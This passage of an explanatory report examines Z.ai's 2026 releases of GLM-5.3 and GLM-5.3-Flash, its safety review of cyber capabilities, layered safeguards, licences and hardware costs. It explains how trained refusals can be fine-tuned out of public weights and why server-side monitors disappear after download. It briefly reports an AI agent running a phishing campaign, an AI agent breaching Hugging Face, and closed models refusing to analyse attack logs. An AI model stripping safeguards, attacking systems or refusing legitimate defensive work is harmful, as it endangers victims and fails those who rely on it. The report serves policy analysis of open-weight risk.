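# Z.ai's open release of GLM-5.3-Flash and its safety review of the GLM-5.3 weights

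## The two models and the order of events in August 2026

The Chinese company Z.ai launched two large AI models in August 2026. It launched the stronger one, GLM-5.3, on 14 August as a hosted service only, and held back the weights, citing a safety review of the model's cyber capabilities. On 26 August it announced the cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash (Flash for short), and published its weights the same day. It published the GLM-5.3 weights two days later, on 28 August.

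Z.ai is a Beijing company known in China as Zhipu AI, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which was written for Anthropic, an American competitor. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By late June the price had risen more than 2,000% as investors took notice of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. *New Released*, Z.ai's dated list of releases, includes the flagship models GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.1 in April and GLM-5.2 in June. Z.ai gives away the weights of many of its models and earns money by running them for customers, including subscribers to its programming service, the GLM Coding Plan.

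### Weights, training and exploits

A model of this kind consists mostly of hundreds of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets through training. A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes the file containing them, so anyone can download it, run the model on their own hardware and modify it. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the file, and customers send requests to the developer's servers through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can then screen those requests, watch for misuse and cut a customer off.

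Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the network learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, and sometimes from images and video, which produces the base model. Post-training covers everything after that. The developer shapes the network for particular work, such as writing code, and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Post-training usually costs much less than training a new base model, and it can greatly change what a model can do.

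The safety review concerned software security. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could abuse, such as a failure to check the length of an input. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do, because they cannot repair a flaw they don't know about. Exploits are closer to weapons, although security teams also write them to prove that a flaw is serious.

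A developer cannot take back weights once it has published them. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open*, a commentary on Z.ai's June release, presented this as an advantage for customers, because no government or company can remotely revoke a copy that a user has downloaded. It also means that a developer that discovers a danger after release can delete its own page but not the copies. On Hugging Face, where Z.ai publishes its weights, the *GLM-5.3* model card at one point showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month and 37 quantizations, which are compressed versions that need less memory. Downloads are not the same as users, but a recall would have to reach a very large number of machines.

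Safeguards also weaken once the weights are public, because the developer's filters and monitoring run on its own servers. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can train those refusals out again. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts. Critics made a similar point about GLM-5.3 to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, and added that outsiders can combine a downloaded model with their own tools. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it would have no control over how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Any checks that depended on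 Z.ai alone having the model therefore had to happen before the release.

### From GLM-5.2 to the GLM-5.3 weights

Z.ai had previously launched a model before releasing its weights. Late on 13 June, its co-founder Tang Jie announced on X that GLM-5.2 was "Fully Open". Subscribers to the Coding Plan were to get the model that night, with the API following the next week, but The Context found no weights newer than GLM-5.1's on Hugging Face. CAISI and Z.ai's *New Released* both date the open-weight release to 16 June. The weights came under the permissive MIT License, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*.

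Z.ai does not appear to have given a safety reason for those three days. Tang's post was about politics, according to The Context's summary. A day earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and Tang responded by promising "radical openness". The Context criticised the announcement for lacking benchmarks, a model card and downloadable files, and mentioned no review that might explain why the files were missing.

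GLM-5.3 followed on Friday 14 August. This time Z.ai said in advance that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Reports from the first days disagree about who could use GLM-5.3 in the meantime. Axios described a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners, and a WIRED story reposted by ChinaTechNews.com, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), also described a limited release to trusted partners. KrASIA reported that only the most sensitive cyber functions were limited to partners and verified users, under a scheme that Z.ai calls trusted access. KrASIA's account fits better with what Z.ai was selling. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists Coding Plan subscriptions from $18 to $168 a month and ordinary API prices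 for the model, at a time when the weights were still unreleased. Z.ai's own list has GLM-5.3 under 18 August, four days after the announcement, which may be when wider access opened or only when somebody updated the list.

The GLM-5.3 weights stayed private. On 18 August the Italian firm noze searched Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar Chinese site, and found them on neither, according to its *GLM-5.3* (2026).

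Two days after that check, an unknown model named Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services that give developers access to models from many companies. It handled text, images and video, and it was free for a week, with an advertised capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, another article from The Batch's publisher, describes how early testers tried to identify it. It split text into tokens and processed video the same way Z.ai's models did, and its answers were nearly identical to theirs. Some people instead suspected DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Several Google employees hinted that the model was Google's, according to *谷歌员工碰瓷的Ox大模型真身曝光* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 紫牛新闻.

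The testers who named Z.ai had a precedent. On 6 February, a free, anonymous model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5* recounts how clues soon pointed to Z.ai. The company released GLM-5 six days after Pony Alpha appeared.

Ox Alpha also ran anonymously for six days. On the evening of 26 August, Z.ai announced that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash and put the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT License. The company says in its documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash* that it ran the anonymous test to gather user feedback and served all of the traffic on Chinese AI chips. For the next two days, anyone could download Flash, while GLM-5.3 remained on Z.ai's servers. On 28 August, Z.ai kept to its announced two-week schedule and published the GLM-5.3 weights as well, under its own licence instead of the MIT License.

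| Model | First hosted access (2026) | Weights published | Time between | Z.ai's reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | about 13 June | 16 June | about 3 days | none reported |
| GLM-5.3 | from 14 August | 28 August | 14 days | safety review |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20 August as Ox Alpha, 26 August by name | 26 August | 6 days from the anonymous test, none from the announcement | none; Z.ai described the anonymous test as a way to gather feedback |

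In June, Z.ai had also waited between launching a model and releasing its weights. The wait in August was several times longer, and Z.ai gave a new reason for it. Flash was also hosted before its weights were released, for six days and without Z.ai's name on it. During that time, members of the public could send the model whatever they liked, and Z.ai could observe how it behaved under heavy use. This feedback trial gave the model some exposure before release, but it was not a safety evaluation, and Z.ai did not describe it as one.

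### How the models are related

Despite the shared name, GLM-5.3-Flash is a separate model from GLM-5.3, not a compressed or pruned version of it. GLM-5.3 is the GLM-5.2 base model with more post-training, and Z.ai writes in the *GLM-5.3* model card that "every gain comes from post-training". Flash has its own base model, which Z.ai trained from scratch on a new collection of 30 trillion tokens that included visual material.

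The GLM-5.3 weights that Z.ai held back on 14 August were built on the same base as GLM-5.2, which anyone had been able to download since June. The August review therefore concerned what a further round of training had added. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and had found that its safeguards permitted help with developing exploits.

In that round, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* documentation, the company trained the model in simulated workplaces, with tasks that could take an experienced engineer several days. In one task, the model receives the computing clusters, code and internal documents that an engineer would have, and must find out what is slowing down a training system, fix it and demonstrate a measurable speed-up. Z.ai needed more of these tasks than its staff could write by hand, so it automated much of the work. AI agents collected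 patterns from real jobs and turned them into runnable environments, and another agent attempted each task to confirm that a solution existed. Z.ai then generated automatic checkers that had no access to the reference solution. Each checker first had to accept a correct answer and reject untouched or unfinished work. Z.ai then used its pass-or-fail results as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves by trial and error.

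Z.ai added vulnerability discovery tasks to this mix. It calls the resulting cyber capability "emergent", although it had expected the model to get better at finding flaws. The company says it was surprised by how fast the ability grew with more training and by how the model began to plan complete attacks in several stages.

Flash differs from GLM-5.3 in architecture as well as training. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of 753 billion parameters, by Hugging Face's count, though Tang gives a total of 743 billion for the same base. Flash uses 18 billion of 320 billion. The larger change is in attention, the part of a network that relates each token to earlier ones and requires much more computation when a text is long. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka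 counts 34 layers with a form of linear attention, which carries forward a running summary of the text, and 11 layers that attend directly to selected earlier passages. Flash also has a built-in image encoder, whereas GLM-5.3 accepts only text.

Raschka describes the expert layers in Flash as a scaled-down version of the GLM-5.2 design. Z.ai reused that design at a smaller size but trained new weights. *GLM-5.3-Flash* evaluates the new base model and compares it with the older GLM-5 base. Tests of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities therefore cannot replace tests of Flash, and the difference in the models' sizes is not enough to determine how much those abilities differ.

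## What Z.ai said about the delay and about Flash

On 14 August, the day it launched GLM-5.3, Z.ai explained why it was delaying the release of the weights. It said the model's cyber abilities had grown faster than it expected and that attackers could use them as well as defenders. When Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, it described the two-week wait as a comprehensive safety evaluation, but it does not appear to have published any results. Z.ai did not mention a safety review of Flash in its launch post or documentation, or explain there why Flash did not need a similar delay.

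### Z.ai's reasons on 14 August

According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, the gains in cyber ability that surprised Z.ai were largest in the later steps of an attack, such as building a working exploit. The model had also begun to plan multi-stage attacks, which reduces the skill a user needs because the model does part of the work of combining separate flaws.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so it expected improvement there. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in The Batch, reported that Z.ai had not planned for the model to more than double GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in developing exploits. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete attack-and-defence operations.

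Z.ai wrote in its launch announcement that these abilities could help defenders find weaknesses earlier and repair them faster, but also created "clear dual-use risks". WIRED quoted the passage in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*.

One of the discoveries that accompanied the launch was a design flaw more than 40 years old in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The model helped uncover it, according to the Chinese technology site Leiphone's *GLM-5.3*. An attacker could use the flaw to multiply the computing load on a server almost 80,000 times with a handful of requests, and could learn what to send from any description precise enough for engineers to repair it. The finding went to CNVD, a Chinese national vulnerability database that coordinates repairs, but someone who finds a similar flaw with a downloaded copy of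 the model could keep it secret.

Z.ai therefore announced a staged release, in which selected security partners would evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before the weights were released. DoNews' *GLM-5.3* reported that Z.ai's Chinese announcement listed two tasks for the waiting period, safety evaluation and "model hardening". Z.ai wanted the hardening to limit the model's usefulness for attacks as far as possible while keeping its usefulness for defence.

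The Chinese wording sets a more demanding goal than the stronger safeguards Z.ai promised in English, because it concerns the model's ability to write exploits, which a model can keep even if it refuses to write them. The two halves of the goal are also in tension, since defenders write exploits too and a model that could no longer attack anything would be less useful to them. The announcement, as DoNews relays it, does not explain how Z.ai planned to separate offensive from defensive abilities.

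### Z.ai's case for an open release

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to how Anthropic handles Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argued open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few providers of closed models should not control them. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote in an X post quoted by Axios. It also called for "an open shield."

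The best evidence for this argument comes from Hugging Face, which disclosed in July that an OpenAI agent had broken into its systems. The company first asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026). It then used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack without its sensitive data leaving its own environment. A defender with a private copy of a model can analyse an attack without depending on a provider's willingness to help or sending confidential logs to anyone.

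However, Hugging Face did this with GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. The incident is a good reason for defenders to want a capable open model, but it is weaker evidence that they needed GLM-5.3's additional ability to build exploits, which had surprised Z.ai.

Z.ai offered another case that did involve GLM-5.3. According to Leiphone, a tracking tool called Ferret flagged a temporary file server in Brazil as unusual, and security researchers used GLM-5.3 to help analyse thousands of open directories and tens of thousands of scattered log files. They reconstructed a phishing campaign run by an AI agent named Neo, which had sent 18,567 convincing emails in less than two months and was targeting accountants and tax firms in one country. Z.ai publicised the case before it released the weights, so the researchers must have used access that Z.ai had arranged or a copy that was not public.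 The case supports giving defenders access to the model, but these researchers evidently did not need a public download.

Z.ai could also provide much of the "Open Source Shield" programme, which it announced with the model, from its own servers. This includes the continuous security audits it promised for important open-source projects, the free model credits it promised to maintainers who apply, and the code-auditing functions it planned to add to ZCode, its programming tool.

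A Z.ai representative told Beijing Daily (北京日报) that only those who control frontier models and core security technology themselves can protect their own digital infrastructure. A government or company outside China would have that control with a downloaded copy of a model, but not with a service hosted by Z.ai.

### The safeguards before and after a download

Z.ai named three technical safeguards for GLM-5.3. Leiphone's article describes them as layers, beginning with the one that a request meets first.

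When a request reaches Z.ai's servers, a small classifier checks it. The classifier is light enough to handle a large volume of traffic and is meant to stop crude abuse quickly. If the request passes, GLM-5.3 starts to work on it while a second system monitors the model's reasoning for signs of the task's real purpose. This can catch a request that looks harmless until the model works out the steps. The last layer is GLM-5.3's own training to refuse attacks.

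According to Leiphone, Z.ai designed the system to judge intent and context, because a list of forbidden keywords would also block defenders. Baptista and Chen list fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised security testing as the legitimate uses that Z.ai wanted to allow. Authorised testing is especially hard to recognise, because a criminal and a hired tester might ask for an exploit against the same server in the same words. Only the tester has the server owner's permission, and the request may contain no reliable evidence of it.

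Trusted access partly addresses this difficulty, because Z.ai knows something about a verified user as well as the request. Like the classifier and the monitor, it works only while the user depends on Z.ai's service.

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it operates | After a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request screening | A small classifier blocks obvious abuse | Z.ai's servers | Gone, unless the new operator installs a filter |
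| Reasoning monitor | A second system watches for harmful intent as the model works | Z.ai's servers | Gone, unless the new operator installs a monitor |
| Trusted access | Z.ai checks who may use the most sensitive functions | Z.ai's accounts and servers | Z.ai cannot check who runs the copy |
| Trained refusal | The model declines malicious tasks | The weights | Present at first, but further training can remove it |

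Leiphone calls trained refusal the most important layer because only the model's own defences still work when developers run it locally. It is unclear whether that judgement came from Z.ai or the reporter, but it is correct about the other layers. A company that hosts GLM-5.3 for its own customers could build similar filters, but an attacker has no reason to.

Refusal is a weaker protection than the article implies when it calls it the only effective shield in a local copy, because it can be trained out. Someone would collect requests that the model refuses, pair each one with a full answer, and train the model further until it imitates those answers. This requires neither Z.ai's permission nor its original training data. It does require expensive hardware for a model of 753 billion parameters, but one group can do the work once and publish the altered copy.

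Modified versions of GLM-5.3 soon appeared. Its Hugging Face model card at one point listed three fine-tuned models, though the count does not show whether fine-tuning had removed refusals from any of them. Z.ai had conceded at launch that it could not control such changes.

Hardening could have lasted longer if Z.ai had managed to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights, because teaching a model those skills again is usually harder than teaching it to stop refusing. But the GLM-5.2 weights were already public, and Z.ai had shown that post-training alone could build strong cyber abilities on the same base. A determined and well-funded group could try to repeat that post-training on GLM-5.2, whatever Z.ai did to GLM-5.3.

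### Access during the two weeks

Z.ai's English and Chinese statements gave different impressions of who could use GLM-5.3 during the wait. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said in an English post on X that it would first share the model with a select group of launch partners and later expand access "through a consistent and responsible process". The same day, it announced in Chinese that GLM-5.3 was available to every Coding Plan subscriber and that new customers could sign up. DoNews' *GLM-5.3* also lists ZCode and AutoClaw, two of Z.ai's own products, as offering the model immediately. Several outside programming platforms, including OpenCode, had early access.

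Phoenix Technology's *GLM-5.3* reported that the API followed on 19 August, at the same price as GLM-5.2's. The API release is probably why Z.ai's own list of releases gives the date 18 August, given the time difference between China and the United States.

Paying customers could therefore use the hosted model from the first day. The promise to let security partners go first makes sense only if it referred to something subscribers did not get, most likely the sensitive cyber functions covered by trusted access. Neither Baptista and Chen nor KrASIA specify what those functions were. It is also unclear what an organisation had to prove to get them. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a third-party demonstration page that copies an application form for the scheme, invites organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology to explore "potential collaboration opportunities"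 but sets out no criteria for admission.

The early opening to subscribers suggests that Z.ai considered its server-side protections good enough for general use on 14 August. It postponed the release of the weights, which would make those protections optional.

When Z.ai launched the API on 19 August, it also set the end of the review in advance, giving the release date as Friday of the following week, 28 August. A firm date helps developers plan, but it is less reassuring in a safety review because a serious finding might need more time to fix. In the statements these reports relay, Z.ai did not say what result would have led it to postpone or cancel the release.

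### The statement of 28 August

Z.ai's fullest known statement about the completed review is one sentence from Li Zixuan, whom the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes as a person in charge at Z.ai. According to IT之家's *GLM-5.3*, Li said that because of the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities, the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before publishing the weights. The word "added" implies that these weeks came on top of Z.ai's normal preparations, but Li described neither the normal checks nor the extra ones.

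Li also mentioned a security review that some very large companies must pass before offering GLM-5.3 as a service. The GLM-5.3 License requires that review, which is unrelated to the evaluation Z.ai carried out in August.

Two weeks earlier the company had promised hardening as well as evaluation, but Li's remarks, as IT之家 reports them, cover only the evaluation. The *GLM-5.3* model card mentions no hardening or other difference between the published weights and the model Z.ai had been hosting since 14 August, and its cyber scores are identical to those Z.ai announced at launch.

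Z.ai's stated aim in its Chinese announcement was to reduce the model's ability to attack, but the card gives no evidence that the hardening did so. Lower scores on the exploit benchmarks would have been the obvious evidence, and the scores are identical. Z.ai may still have changed the model without repeating the tests, or strengthened its refusals in a way that did not affect tasks of this kind.

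The card is very detailed about other matters, including the cyber benchmarks, for which it lists the time limits, the sampling settings and some of the websites the model could reach during a test. Neither the card nor Li's reported statement includes the safety review's results, the standard the model had to meet, the reviewers' names or a list of changes. Z.ai may have good reasons to keep some findings private, since a report on how testers got past the safeguards could help others do the same. It could still have published the number of attempts, the share that succeeded before and after hardening, or the names of the partners who took part.

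*GLM-5.3*, an article on the launch by the business news outlet Yicai, names Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu laboratory among more than ten teams that had worked with Z.ai since GLM-5.2 to find vulnerabilities in real software. Searching other people's code with a model is different from judging whether the model is safe to release. The teams may also have examined GLM-5.3 before the weights came out, but the article does not say that they did.

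On the day the review was announced, Leiphone reported that Z.ai and several Chinese security laboratories had drawn up a specialised framework for cybersecurity evaluation in September 2025. Z.ai therefore had some experience in measuring models' cybersecurity abilities and may have used the framework in August, though the article does not connect it to the review.

### Z.ai's silence about a review of Flash

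Z.ai had released Flash two days before Li's statement, while the review of GLM-5.3 was still under way. In its launch post on X, the company advertised a competitive price, support for several kinds of media, and a context window (the amount of material the model can consider at once) of one million tokens. The post also covered the model's size, its licence, the Ox Alpha trial and the Chinese chips. It did not mention cyber capabilities, safeguards or a safety review.

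The documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash* covers similar topics at greater length. Z.ai explains how the architecture reduces costs and how engineers adapted the software to the limited memory of the Chinese chips. It suggests using Flash to build websites and games, edit video, prepare financial reports and operate ordinary computer programs by clicking and typing. The documentation does not discuss how Flash could help an attacker, or mention the request screening, reasoning monitor or trusted access that Z.ai had announced for GLM-5.3 less than two weeks earlier.

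News coverage adds no explanation from Z.ai. TechNode reported Flash's size, the types of input it accepts and the anonymous trial. The Batch covered the delay of GLM-5.3 and the immediate release of Flash in one article, but gave no reason from Z.ai for treating them differently.

Li's remarks on 28 August were about GLM-5.3 and, as reported, made no comparison with Flash. If Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its advanced cyber capabilities, it may have thought Flash was less capable in that area, but this is only a reasonable guess about Z.ai's thinking.

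Z.ai's description of Flash also leaves its cyber abilities unclear. GLM-5.3's cyber gains came from post-training, and Flash went through its own post-training. Z.ai says Flash is clearly better than GLM-5.2 at coding and describes some of the reinforcement learning behind that improvement, mainly for programs with a visual interface. Z.ai does not say in the documentation whether Flash was also trained to find vulnerabilities. From these descriptions alone, Flash could have gained some of the same abilities as GLM-5.3, or its different training could have left it well behind.

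In the launch post and documentation, Z.ai did not report testing Flash for cyber risk before 26 August or state that Flash posed less risk than GLM-5.3. It may have run such a test without announcing it, since companies never publish many of their internal tests and the anonymous trial would not have prevented a separate evaluation.

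## What the two licences allow, and what it takes to run the models

The licences put few limits on who can use the published weights. The MIT License lets anyone use, change and sell Flash. The GLM-5.3 License gives nearly the same freedom, but very large companies that sell access to AI models must first pass a security review by Z.ai. Neither licence forbids using the models for attacks. Hardware is a bigger obstacle, especially for GLM-5.3, whose files total 756 GB, but people who cannot buy the machines can rent them.

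### The MIT License on Flash

The MIT License is a short standard text that software developers have used for decades. Flash comes with the unmodified version, according to *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash*, Laurent's (2026) guide for the consultancy IntuitionLabs. This licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the model without paying a licence fee.

The only condition is that every copy, or substantial part of a copy, include the copyright notice and the licence text. A company that improves Flash can therefore keep its changes secret and charge for the result. The rest of the licence is a disclaimer. Z.ai provides the model "as is", without warranty, and accepts no liability for the consequences of its use.

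### The GLM-5.3 License and its revenue clause

Z.ai wrote the GLM-5.3 License for this one model, in English and Chinese. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence follows the MIT text almost word for word and adds explicit rights to run, deploy and fine-tune the model and to make derivative works. Those rights cover the weights, the configuration files and the code for running and training the model. The licence also includes a warranty disclaimer, according to Zro's *Model licenses*, the legal page of a service that offers GLM-5.3.

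The main departure from the MIT licence is a clause about "Model as a Service" businesses, quoted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). A company must pass Z.ai's security review if it or an affiliate runs such a business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any consecutive 12 months. The threshold counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI.

A Model as a Service business gives third parties access to inference (running the model to get answers) or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes end-user products in which the model only powers particular features, and companies that only pass requests on to models hosted by someone else.

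Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review. The clause requires it to do so "reasonably", which would give a rejected company some grounds to object, but the clause sets no pass mark or deadline. It also doesn't define "affiliates". Brand and Lambert note that the Chinese version uses 关联方 (related parties), which Chinese law defines. A company might therefore need a review because of a business it doesn't consider its own.

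Z.ai has described the clause more narrowly than it is written. IT之家's *GLM-5.3* reports that Li Zixuan of Z.ai said a company with annual revenue above $10 billion needs the review only if it plans to offer GLM-5.3 to outsiders as a model service. Under the licence, a company that meets both conditions needs the review before using the model "for any commercial purpose". A large cloud company that wanted GLM-5.3 only for its own programmers would therefore need a review under the licence, although Li's description would exempt it. Z.ai probably intended what Li described, but a cautious legal department would follow the licence text.

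The licence appears to have no list of forbidden uses. Both noze and the German site KIberblick, which read the full text for its article *GLM-5.3*, describe the revenue clause as the only added restriction. Z.ai has set stricter terms before, in Zhipu AI's *The glm-4-9b License* for an older and much smaller model, which prohibited military and illegal uses and required commercial users to register. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also bans some uses of its M3 model.

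As noze points out, the revenue clause alone keeps GLM-5.3 from meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, because one kind of use requires the licensor's permission. Flash's licence has no such condition.

### The licences in four cases

Suppose a small start-up sells bookkeeping software built on one of the models. With Flash, it only has to keep the notice. The same is true of GLM-5.3, because the company earns far less than $10 billion and its product uses the model for particular features. It could even sell direct access to GLM-5.3 without a review. If a large cloud company bought the start-up, the two would probably be affiliates, in which case the start-up would need a review even for its bookkeeping software.

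**A large cloud provider hosting the model.** A cloud provider can host Flash freely if it keeps the notice. The revenue clause in the GLM-5.3 License is aimed at large providers such as Amazon, whose revenue is far above the threshold. AWS's *Z.AI*, a documentation page for its model-hosting service Bedrock, lists GLM-5.3 among the available models. Under the licence's text, Amazon needed to pass the review before hosting the model, but it is unclear whether it did so or reached a separate agreement with Z.ai. Amazon needed no review when it added GLM-5 to Bedrock in March, because Z.ai still used the MIT License for its flagship models (AWS, *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

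Microsoft instead offers GLM-5.3 through another company, Fireworks AI, which runs the model on its own infrastructure. Microsoft's catalogue page, *FW-GLM-5.3*, labels the model a "Non-Microsoft Product". This arrangement seems to fit the exception for passing on requests, but that exception may not be enough for Microsoft, which also sells access to models on its own servers. Microsoft could make the simpler argument that it isn't using the weights, because Fireworks runs them. Fireworks offers other models through Microsoft in the same way, so the arrangement is not necessarily a response to the licence.

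Cloudflare hosts GLM-5.3 itself but needs no review, because its revenue is well below $10 billion. A much smaller host that screened no requests wouldn't need one either. The clause selects companies by revenue, which is a poor guide to how carefully they prevent misuse.

A large bank can normally use GLM-5.3 internally without a review, even if it earns more than $10 billion a year, because it does not usually sell access to AI models and its own employees are not third parties. The bank would need to check its affiliates, because a subsidiary that rented out models could bring the whole group under the review clause. With both models, the disclaimer may matter more in practice, because the licence would give the bank no claim against Z.ai if the model introduced an error into the bank's payment software.

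The MIT License doesn't prohibit using a model in an attack, and the GLM-5.3 revenue clause doesn't apply to an anonymous attacker without a large hosting business. Both licences also allow someone to train out the model's refusals and publish the altered copy. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, regardless of the software licence.

A ban on attacks would add little protection. To enforce it, Z.ai would have to discover the breach, identify the attacker and sue in a court with power over that person. Attackers already risk prison, so a possible copyright claim is unlikely to deter them. Z.ai also collects no names through the download page. The repository record for *GLM-5.3* shows that the files are not gated, so users can download them without requesting access.

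A ban would have more effect on companies that obey the law, since hosts could copy it into their own terms and close the accounts of customers who broke it. The revenue clause also has more effect on such companies. Z.ai can easily see when Amazon offers its model, and Amazon has a reason to comply because it has a business to protect.

### File sizes and compressed versions

The size of a model's files depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one. Z.ai stores nearly all of GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters in 8 bits, or one byte, each. The total is about 756 GB. Flash has 321 billion parameters, and its weights take up about 306 GiB, which is 329 GB in the units used for GLM-5.3. (The repository record also shows that Z.ai created the GLM-5.3 page on 25 August, which may explain why noze gives that date for the release.)

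A computer needs to hold almost the whole file in memory to run GLM-5.3 at a useful speed. The model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, but it uses different ones for different tokens, so the others have to be available.

Quantization reduces the memory requirement by rounding the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, published quantized versions of both models. In its guides to *GLM-5.3* and *GLM-5.3-Flash*, it measured how often each quantized version and the original ranked the same next token first.

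| Version | GLM-5.3 size | GLM-5.3 agreement | Flash size | Flash agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, labelled 1-bit | 217 GB | 73% | 93 GB | 71% |
| 2-bit | 254 GB | 81% | 109 GB | 78% |
| 3-bit | 343 GB | 89% | 148 GB | 86% |
| 4-bit | 467 GB | 94% | 200 GB | 92% |
| 8-bit, as Z.ai published it | 756 GB | not listed | 329 GB | not listed |
| 16-bit | 1,508 GB | not listed | 642 GB | not listed |

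The labels are approximate because this kind of compression stores some parts of the network more precisely than others. The smallest GLM-5.3 file averages about 2.3 bits per parameter.

The 217 GB version is the minimum for running GLM-5.3, but its most likely next token differs from the original's more than a quarter of the time. Many of those differences are harmless, and Unsloth used this version to make a working Snake game. But small errors can accumulate over a long task, and developing an exploit can take hundreds of steps. Unsloth did not report cyber tests of the compressed versions. Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.3 therefore can't be assumed to hold for a 217 GB copy.

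Unsloth recommends its 4-bit or 5-bit files for GLM-5.3, which it found very close to the original. The practical minimum for keeping most of the model's ability is therefore about 467 GB. The 4-bit file for Flash is 200 GB, smaller than even the most compressed GLM-5.3 file.

### Who can run the models

Flash can run on a powerful desktop computer. Unsloth's 120 GB version, a smaller 3-bit file than the one in the table, fits on a Mac with 128 GB of memory or on one DGX Spark, a small AI computer from Nvidia. GLM-5.3 needs about twice as much memory, even when heavily compressed. For a 239 GB version, Unsloth suggests a 256 GB Mac Studio or two DGX Sparks.

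Thunder Compute's guide to the previous model, which is the same size, is *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth*. It puts a 256 GB Mac Studio at about $14,000 and a 512 GB one at over $24,000. KIberblick puts the 512 GB machine at just over €10,000 and says it could barely load the 467 GB version. At either price, a small company or a criminal group could afford one, but few people would buy one out of curiosity.

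The 8-bit models are harder to run. Unsloth estimates that GLM-5.3 needs 810 GB of memory and Flash 350 GB, which usually means a server with several data-centre chips. KIberblick concludes that GLM-5.3 is realistic for hosting companies and firms with their own clusters, but not for a machine on a developer's desk.

Early download figures fit this difference. By 2 September, noze counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of GLM-5.3. Hardware explains only part of the gap, since Flash had been available two days longer and also handles images and video.

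People without suitable hardware can pay a company to run the model for them, but they remain subject to that company's safeguards. Cloudflare charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, so a job that read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $18.40. The same job would cost $2 with Flash at Z.ai's list prices, which Laurent gives as $0.15 and $0.50.

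Customers can also rent a machine and run their own copy of the model on it, which gives them the same control over the model as owning the machine. A rental company may know who is paying, but it doesn't normally check each request to the model. Spheron, which rents out graphics processors, published instructions for GLM-5.3 on the day the weights became available.

KIberblick argues that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford hardware for a 217 GB model could already have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. That is a fair point about cost, but KIberblick acknowledges that no provider can block a self-hosted model. Attackers can rent a large server, so they need only the money and skill to run it for as long as the attack takes.

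## Z.ai's own tests of the two models

Z.ai published scores for GLM-5.3 on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The model was about as good as the best closed models at reproducing known vulnerabilities. It was worse than them at turning vulnerabilities into exploits, but far better than GLM-5.2. Z.ai does not appear to have published cybersecurity scores for Flash. Flash comes close to GLM-5.3 on general tests of coding and office work, but models with similar general scores can differ several-fold in how many exploits they write.

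### What the three benchmarks ask of a model

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known software flaw. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs until something breaks. In the standard version of the test, the model receives a short description of the flaw and the source code from before the repair. It must write an input, such as a malformed image file, that triggers the flaw. It can try an input, look at the program's output and try again.

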